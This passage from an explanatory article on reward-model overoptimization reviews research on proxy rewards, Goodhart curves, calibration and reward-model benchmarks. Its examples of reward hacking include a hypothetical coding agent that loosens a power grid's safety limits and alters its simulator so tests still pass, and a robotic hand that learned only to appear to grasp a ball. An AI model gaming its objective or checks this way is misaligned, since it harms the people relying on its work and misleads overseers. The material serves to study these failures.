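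Assumptions that are weaker than independence but sound sufficient may not guarantee that the true reward grows without limit. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are standard normal. Responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with variance 4, and all others are scored exactly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But at high scores, mediocre responses with large errors are far more common than excellent responses scored exactly. The average true reward is 0.74 among responses scoring at least 1, but only 0.32 among those scoring at least 4. Kwa and colleagues give the limit at ever higher scores as 0, but it is actually 1, because within the noisy group, responses with a true reward near 1 need the least error to reach a high score. Their conclusion still holds, since the true reward doesn't grow without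 limit.

### Falls without noise or unfamiliar inputs

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimizing a proxy makes the true reward fall, using small decision problems where they could compute every reward exactly. An agent moved through a grid of up to 14 by 14 cells, a tree or a randomly generated system. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength.

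The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. That percentage depends on how the proxies were generated, and they ranged from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated to the true reward, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in language-model training.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The average reward is a linear function of the coordinates, so every reward function has one fixed direction of steepest increase. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, optimizing the proxy raises both rewards at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the direction that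 still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

For example, let an agent spend a share $x$ of its time writing code and a share $y$ checking it. The true reward is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $2x + y$, so their gradients are 37 degrees apart. If the agent starts idle and follows the proxy's gradient, it adds two minutes of writing for each minute of checking. When no idle time is left, $x$ is 2/3, $y$ is 1/3 and the true reward is 1.33. The proxy can then rise only if the agent replaces checking with writing. By the time the agent only writes, the proxy has risen from 1.67 to 2 and the true reward has fallen to 1. The proxy contains no noise, and its formula is the same everywhere. The true reward falls because time is limited, so the agent gives up checking, which the proxy undervalues, to do more writing.

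Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two directions. The agent should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example this threshold is 1.34. The gain is 2.24 on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so the agent stops at the corner and keeps its 1.33. In their experiments the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the environment. The rule stops the agent as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If $\theta$ is set too low, the true reward may still fall.

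### Does a wrong objective lead to catastrophe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Its example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so the code still passes.

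In their mathematical model, the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns how the environment works. The agent then knows the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Because the agent effectively has a perfect simulator, the harm comes entirely from using it to maximize the wrong objective.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the best policy that anyone could choose with no information, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The other is perfect maximization of a reward function unrelated to the true one, which they take to be far worse. An expected true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two counts as catastrophic. To avoid this, the proxy must carry at least the following amount of information about the true reward:

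$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\epsilon} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\epsilon}\right]\ \text{bits}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. An outcome's attainability is the agent's chance of achieving it if it tries, averaged over possible environments, and $p$ is the highest attainability of any outcome. A low $p$ raises the requirement because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and has to identify good ones for about $1/p$ contingencies. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bracketed term is 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

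The theorem limits the average true reward but doesn't give the probability of catastrophe. With a threshold of 0.5, an average of 0.45 counts as catastrophic even if half the cases have a true reward of 0.9 and the other half have 0. The theorem also relies on assumptions that fit reward models badly.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn anything about one outcome from another, however similar. If that were so, no reward model could score new responses better than chance, yet those of Gao and colleagues improved on held-out comparisons as they were trained on more data. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes and replaces $p$ with the attainability of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable in a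 predictable environment. They illustrate this with the extreme case in which either every outcome in a group is possible or none is. But if a group has 10 million outcomes, each independently possible with a probability of one in a million, the agent can reach at least one of them with a probability of 99.995 per cent, and the factor $1/p$ drops from a million to about one. This case seems at least as plausible as theirs, because a grid can keep running in a great many slightly different ways.

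Whether the requirement is prohibitive also depends on the numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes. But the bracketed term in the formula depends on how hard it is to find a safe outcome, not on the length of its full description. If one outcome in a million is safe, finding one takes about 20 bits. Safe outcomes may be far rarer than that if most possible logs are random characters, but a short rule could exclude nearly all such logs, contrary to the independence assumption.

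For a reward model that scores only the text of a response, the outcome is the response itself. The agent can produce any response it chooses, so $p$ is 1 and the requirement in the example is 2.3 bits. The theorem is more relevant to agents that act in an environment their designers can't foresee.

Finally, the agent maximizes its proxy exactly and the designer never revises it. Marklund and colleagues prove that weaker optimization can help. For any limit on the information a proxy can carry, however small, some proxy within that limit gives a better result than the best uninformed policy when optimized under a strong enough KL penalty. This holds as long as the uninformed policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in their actual results. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or choose the strength of the penalty.

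## What happens when reward models are optimized in experiments?

Experimenters don't observe the true reward during optimization, so they need another way to tell whether it rises or falls. Human judgements would work, but tracing a whole curve takes a great many of them because the differences are small. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, and most later experiments follow their design.

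### A reward model in place of human judges

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. The base policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters, produced pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They kept the other 10,000 to measure validation loss, the average loss on comparisons not used in training. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, a common algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty.

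One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the responses that best-of-n kept when the proxy had 12 million parameters:

| Draws | Response kept | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
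| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer is a sponge. Between 10 and 100 draws, the search replaces it with a tornado, which gets a much higher score from the proxy and a much lower one from the gold model. But the gold model is also imperfect, since it scores a pothole higher than a sponge.

### The shape of the curve

Single prompts give jagged results like these, but the average over many prompts is smooth. Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward $R$ against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and found two formulas that fit well:

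$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The gold reward rises quickly at first when $\alpha$ is high and starts to fall early when $\beta$ is high.

For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the gold reward peaks at 0.60 when $d$ is 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 draws, and falls to 0.40 by 60,000 draws. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak's height and moves it to 16 nats, which would take far more draws than a developer could practically make.

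For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The formula can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope becomes infinite. The researchers tried versions without this fault, but they either predicted the later part of the curve less well or needed an extra coefficient.

A formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit many curves after the fact, so a prediction made in advance is better evidence than a good fit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then extended the search to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold rewards. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, even where the gold reward was falling.

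### What moves the peak

The size of the proxy model has the most regular effect. $\beta$ falls smoothly as the proxy grows, approximately with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changes, so a larger proxy mainly delays the decline and raises the peak.

More comparisons also raise the gold reward and reduce its later fall, although the coefficients follow no clean trend. New comparisons help more than further training on old ones. A model that guesses at random has a validation loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684 and did not change the gold reward after optimization. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and performed substantially better.

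Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner, though a more capable policy might be expected to. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

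Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward eventually peaks higher.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward a policy reached at a given KL divergence but not its gold reward, so the penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

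### How much a dataset can improve a policy

Gao and colleagues left open how the best achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit. Suppose that the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. A developer has $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come, and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The base policy takes no account of the rewards, so its average gold reward is $\mu$. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain $\Delta$ over the base policy satisfies

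$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The proof treats the KL budget and the data separately. For the budget, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any function $g$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^{g}$ under the base policy. Let $g$ be $t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward of the response and $t$ is any positive number. Under the base policy $R$ is normal, so the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, and therefore

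$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from the data depends on how many responses were compared, which is at most $2M$ for $M$ comparisons. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of $Z$, where $Z$ is the largest value of $R-\mu$ among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none is above average. On average, at most $2pM$ compared responses suit the prompt. Since the exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most $1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. This is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, because $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ is never below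 1. The exponential function is convex, so $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ can't exceed the average of $e^{tZ}$ and obeys the same limit. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$ as before limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The limit $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ equals $1.41\,\sigma d$, which explains why Gao and colleagues' curves begin roughly in proportion to $d$. The limit is also fairly tight. With exact scores and normally distributed rewards, best-of-1,000 gains 3.24 standard deviations, compared with a limit of 3.44 at its KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

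Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the limit. The developer first uses $M$ comparisons to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives a complete ranking. For a new prompt, the developer draws about $e^K$ of the ranked responses that suit it and returns the best. If $K$ and the number of suitable ranked responses are large, the gain from this method is at least about $1/\sqrt 2$ of the limit. The result also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which case the developer ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win.

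### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses, or 300 pairs, for each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They evaluated the proxies on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy at any $n$ up to 8,192.

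The experiments also used exponential tilting, which weights each of the 8,192 responses by the exponential of its proxy reward times a constant. This approximates the exact solution of KL-penalized training without training a policy. Some runs replaced the exact labels with noisy ones, which changed about a third of the labels.

With $K$ free to vary, the theory predicts that the peak gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$. The researchers fitted a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ to ten values of $M$ and compared it with lines in $\log M$, $\sqrt M$ and $M$. The table gives the share of variance that each line explains in four of the ten settings.

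| Proxy parameters | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they barely distinguish $\log M$ from $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, the two fits did not differ significantly in any setting, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better according to the statistical test.

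It is hard to tell whether the gain follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ is nearly a straight line in $\log M$ over this range. A line through its values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons differs from the curve by at most about 4 per cent of the total rise. Even a thousand times more data would separate the two only moderately. Going from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons would add 85 per cent of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 if the gain follows the square root, and 111 per cent if it follows the logarithm. In both cases, each tenfold increase in data adds a modest amount.

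The experiment tests the formula better than it tests the reasoning behind it. In the proof, a comparison is informative only about the two responses compared. None of the 128 test prompts appeared in the training data, so the proxies could succeed only by generalizing to new responses. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for this generalization, but they don't measure it. The gold rewards also weren't normally distributed. They were skewed towards low scores within each of the four prompts examined.

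The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a greater variety of prompts. The same number of comparisons spread over more prompts might give a different curve.

### How hard to optimize with a given dataset

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. Best-of-n has a divergence of roughly $\log n - 1$, so it reaches this budget at about $2.7\,pM$ draws. The recommended number of draws therefore grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, and ten times as many comparisons raise the recommended budget by 2.3 nats. The following table gives the limit on the gain, in standard deviations of the gold reward, and the recommended budget for three values of $p$.

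| $p$ | Limit with 600 comparisons | Limit with 300,000 comparisons | Budget with 300,000 (nats) | Equivalent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77 | 5.16 | 12.6 | 815,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.26 | 4.17 | 8.0 | 8,150 |
| 0.001 | 1.26 | 3.58 | 5.7 | 815 |

The recommendation is most useful for adjusting a budget that already works. If a developer has found that 500 draws work well with a certain dataset, she can try 5,000 after collecting ten times as many comparisons of the same kind. To set the first budget, she would need to know $p$, and plausible values of $p$ give budgets that differ by a factor of a thousand.

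The proxy in the theorem's proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so maximizing it under a looser budget never lowers the expected gold reward. Beyond $\log(pM)$, further optimization brings no gain. Trained reward models lack this guarantee, and the evidence that optimizing them can lower the gold reward comes from experiments rather than the theorem. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have.

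### Does held-out accuracy predict the result?

A developer can test reward models on held-out comparisons. If accuracy on them predicted the result of optimization, she could choose the reward model with the best test score, much as a scientist might choose the simulator that best predicts new observations. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and training data. They plotted validation loss against the gold reward from best-of-1,000 sampling and described the support for this idea as weak.

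Accuracy alone can't determine how well a reward model works for reinforcement learning, because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks responses, while training also depends on the distances between their scores. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, make a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If all the likely responses score nearly the same, the policy barely changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that as the variance of the scores falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

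To test this, the researchers trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The reward models differed in how many of their training comparisons used responses from the base policy. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models. A sixth reward model ranked every pair exactly as the gold model did but gave likely responses very similar scores. The researchers put all the scores on one scale because multiplying a model's scores by a constant changes their variance.

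| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on base-policy responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the base policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the base policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the base policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For about the first two passes over the prompts, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold reward itself, whose variance was only 0.256. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores, −0.28 with its accuracy on base-policy responses and −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and overall accuracy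 had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations come from six reward models. The researchers built one of them to be accurate and slow, and they acknowledge that this is why accuracy often looks harmful here. Their result also concerns speed. When training ran longer, the gold reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but badly on the base policy's own responses tended to cause overoptimization.

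Best-of-n differs because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, however close together the scores are.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy on fixed sets of responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated with worse results after training.

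*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. A reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results. They predict PPO results less reliably, because those also depend on which language model the reward model was trained from. If the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages, the trained policy can be much worse than expected from the reward model's benchmark score. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply taking the highest-scoring reward model.

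In a larger comparison, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured the gain in gold reward. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and this gain stayed below 0.4 for every language model and was sometimes negative. They computed accuracy on the training prompts, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the weak correlation.

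The researchers argue that ordinary accuracy counts many errors that don't matter. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but scores the bad one below the policy's current average, training will still make the bad response rarer. They defined a version of accuracy that ignores such mistakes. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

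Some reward model errors can help the policy reach the best response. Suppose that the best response has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10 per cent, and all others have a reward of −1, so the average reward is −0.82. In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' model, training raises a response's log-weight at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average. The rate is $0.001 \times 1.82 = 0.0018$ for the best response and $0.1 \times 1.62 = 0.16$ for the mediocre one, about 90 times faster. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response first and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves directly to the best response.

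The same mechanism protects a policy, for a while, from rare responses with undeserved high scores. Shang and colleagues prove that errors confined to sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect training up to a given time. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a one-in-a-million response with the top score ends up with 99.8 per cent of the probability, because that calculation gives the exact optimum and training may stop long before the policy reaches it. The protection is limited, because the maximum probability that the theorem allows for these responses shrinks exponentially with training time. In one simple case, it is about one in a million after one unit of time and four in 100 billion after two.

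An example from *R-Align* (2026) shows how little a benchmark may reveal. The paper compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. These are language models that write an assessment before choosing the better response.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |

The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on later tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. A single pair of models isn't enough to establish how common such reversals are, but the score differences didn't indicate that one would occur.

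Better benchmarks may close some of this gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, and it reports much better correlation than other benchmarks with results under both best-of-n and PPO.

### Best-of-n as a rehearsal for training

Reward models that perform similarly under best-of-n can perform differently under PPO, so screening them with best-of-n before training takes little compute but may not show which ones will do well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tested several 3-billion-parameter reward models on a 1-billion-parameter policy, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model. A standard Bradley–Terry model and two alternatives performed similarly under best-of-n on 500 prompts. Under PPO, the two alternatives quickly got worse, while the standard model did not show the same rapid decline.

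This would make sense if the reward models' errors were mainly on responses that are rare under the base policy but become common during training. A reward model that fails under a moderate best-of-n search is probably a poor choice for training, but one that passes still hasn't been tested on the responses that training may lead to.

The proxy reward reached during the search is also an unreliable measure of the gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with up to 405 draws on 1,000 prompts. The proxy reward rose for all three, and the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest scores, but the gold model scored those responses lowest.

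### What a gold model leaves out

All these experiments measure how well one model imitates another. Gao and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to human judges, for instance because the errors of different reward models are correlated. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate long or confident answers, optimization will exploit that shared error and raise the gold reward too. The gold reward would then fall later, and by less, than the true reward.

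The experiments could also overstate the harm from optimization because their proxy reward models were small. The 12-million-parameter proxy that Gao and colleagues used to study the effect of data was 500 times smaller than the gold model, and Aouad and colleagues' proxies were at least 17 times smaller than theirs. A developer can use a much larger reward model, which may make fewer exploitable errors. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model still improved accuracy on school mathematics at 8,192 draws. But human preferences may be harder to learn than a gold model's scores, so we can't predict where the peak would be from size alone.

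As a partial check, Shang and colleagues had a GPT model, instead of the gold model, judge the trained policies. The trends were similar, but the judge was again a language model. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and trained policies among the things they have yet to test.

Even human labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A proxy that predicted those labels perfectly would still have rewarded this behavior, and researchers who used the labels as the gold standard would have found no overoptimization.

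## Would well-calibrated scores make a reward model safe to maximize?

In the experiments, the gold reward fell once a longer search favoured higher-scoring responses that were worse than lower-scoring ones. This couldn't happen under best-of-n if, for each prompt, every score equalled the average true reward of the responses that receive it. A stronger form of calibration would protect against any kind of search. Both guarantees depend on conditions that trained reward models may not meet.

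### When the score is a posterior mean

Suppose a statistician has a prior over the true rewards $v(y)$ of all responses. She observes data $D$ and scores each response by its posterior mean, $s(y) = \mathbb{E}[v(y) \mid D]$. An optimizer then chooses a response $Y$ using only the data and perhaps some random numbers. Given the data, the choice is independent of the true rewards, so

$$\mathbb{E}[v(Y) \mid D] = \sum_y P(Y = y \mid D)\,\mathbb{E}[v(y) \mid D]$$
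$$= \sum_y P(Y = y \mid D)\,s(y) = \mathbb{E}[s(Y) \mid D] .$$

The expected true reward equals the expected score, no matter how long the search runs or how far it moves from the base policy. In the earlier example with 100 responses, the posterior mean is half the reward model's score. The winner's raw score averages 3.55, while its posterior mean and true reward both average 1.77, so the optimizer's curse disappears. The proof by Aouad and colleagues relies on the same independence.

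The identity holds only if the prior and the model of the data are correct. Suppose the errors in that example have a standard deviation of 2, but the statistician believes it is 1. She halves the winner's score of 5.61 and expects a true reward of 2.81, but the true reward averages 1.12. She still picks the right response, because halving preserves the order. A wrong prior can also lead to a bad choice. If the prior of the simple machine's operator allows only straight lines, her posterior mean is close to the fitted line, and she still chooses the greatest effort allowed.

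The choice must also depend on no other information about the true rewards. Suppose two responses are each independently worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both score 0.5. An optimizer that sees only the scores gets 0.5 on average. A policy that can tell which response is worse, and picks it because it takes less effort, gets 0.25 on average.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average true reward. A score of 1 could mean a 99 per cent chance of a true reward of 2 and a 1 per cent chance of −98.

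### Calibration on the base policy

Standard training finds one set of network weights and doesn't compute a posterior mean. For some optimization methods, a weaker property is enough: for each prompt, base-policy responses scored $s$ have an average true reward of $s$.

Best-of-n and the ideal KL-penalized policy are two such methods. As formulas given by Balashankar, Sun and colleagues in *InfAlign* (2025) show, both multiply a response's base probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Responses with equal scores therefore keep their relative frequencies, and their average true reward is still $s$. Averaging over scores gives

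$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[s] .$$

Drawing more samples or weakening the KL penalty never lowers the average score, so with calibrated scores it never lowers the average true reward either. It may not help, though. For example, a reward model that gives every response the average true reward for its prompt is perfectly calibrated, but optimizing against it gains nothing.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show what a fall under best-of-n implies about the scores. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at rank $u$. The average true reward of best-of-n and the gain from one more draw are

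$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du, \qquad V_{n+1} - V_n = \int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u) .$$

The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the first $n$ draws all rank below $u$ and the next one ranks above it. If $Q$ never falls as $u$ rises, another draw can't lower the average true reward. With calibrated scores, $Q(u)$ is the score at rank $u$, so it can't fall. A fall in average true reward under best-of-n is therefore evidence of miscalibration. The weight peaks at $u = n/(n+1)$, so a fall near 100 draws suggests miscalibration in roughly the top 1 per cent of scores.

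The earlier example with ordinary, good and overrated responses fits this pattern. There $Q$ is 0 up to rank 0.895, 1 from there to 0.995, and 0 above that. The formula gives $V_n = 0.995^n - 0.895^n$, which rises up to 29 draws and then falls towards zero.

### What rescaling can change

A developer can try to calibrate a reward model by fitting an increasing function from its scores to observed true rewards. If the function is strictly increasing, best-of-n still picks the same response, though the new scores may better predict that response's true reward.

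Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy scores after the experiments. They note that rescaling earlier probably wouldn't have changed their reinforcement learning, because their training algorithm adjusts for the scale of the loss. With a fixed KL penalty, however, scale does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the penalty coefficient $\tau$.

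No strictly increasing function can calibrate the scores in the example with the overrated response, because calibrated scores, if they differ, must rank that response below the good one. A function with a flat section could do it by giving both responses a score of 0.95, their joint average true reward. Best-of-n would then choose between them in proportion to their base probabilities, and the true reward after 1,000 draws would be 0.95 instead of 0.01. To fit such a function, the developer needs labels on the overrated response, which the base policy produces only once in 200 draws.

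### Calibration pooled over prompts

Calibration checks usually combine many prompts, so scores can pass a check and still be wrong for every prompt. For example, if users ask an easy and a hard prompt equally often and every score is 0.4 or 0.6, the scores can be too low for the easy prompt and too high for the hard one, yet still pass because the errors cancel out.

| Prompt | Share scored 0.6 | Their true reward | Share scored 0.4 | Their true reward |
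|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.7 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.2 | 80% | 0.3 |

Across both prompts, responses scored 0.6 have an average true reward of 0.6, and those scored 0.4 have an average of 0.4. But within each prompt, the higher-scoring responses are worse. With many draws, best-of-n almost always returns a response scored 0.6. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.60, while the average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

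Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe a test by Eddie Landesberg that supports a similar conclusion. On 5,000 prompts with four responses each, the overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels greatly overstated how well the judge could choose among responses to the same prompt, because most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. The curve $Q$ avoids this problem because Gui and colleagues rank responses within each prompt before averaging. It gives the correct average for best-of-n, although responses to some prompts may still get worse.

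Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 base-policy responses to each of 10 prompts from a dataset of helpful dialogues and compared the scores with the responses' ranks. On most prompts the scores and ranks differed substantially, and by varying amounts. The researchers call this miscalibration, but their "calibrated reward" is a rank, the share of base-policy responses that a response beats. The same score can therefore mean different ranks for different prompts. The comparison doesn't use true rewards, so it can't show whether score calibration holds.

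Their method replaces scores with ranks before KL-penalized training. The order within each prompt stays the same, so a bad response that the reward model ranks first remains first. The benefit comes from limiting how strongly the policy can favour it. With ranks as rewards, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of the top response by

$$\frac{1}{\tau\,(1 - e^{-1/\tau})} \approx \frac{1}{\tau} \quad \text{for small } \tau .$$

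With the weakest penalty they tried, $\tau = 0.01$, no response becomes more than about 100 times as likely as under the base policy, whereas with raw scores the factor has no fixed limit. They estimate each rank from 100 base-policy responses, so a response that beats all 100 gets the highest possible reward, and the policy gains nothing from a higher raw score.

At the same KL divergence, the trained policies won more often than those from competing methods on two dialogue tasks and did about equally well on summarization. A larger language model judged the responses and agreed with human preferences 76 to 78 per cent of the time. Balashankar and colleagues also report that the ranks reduced reward hacking.

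### Labels for the highest scores

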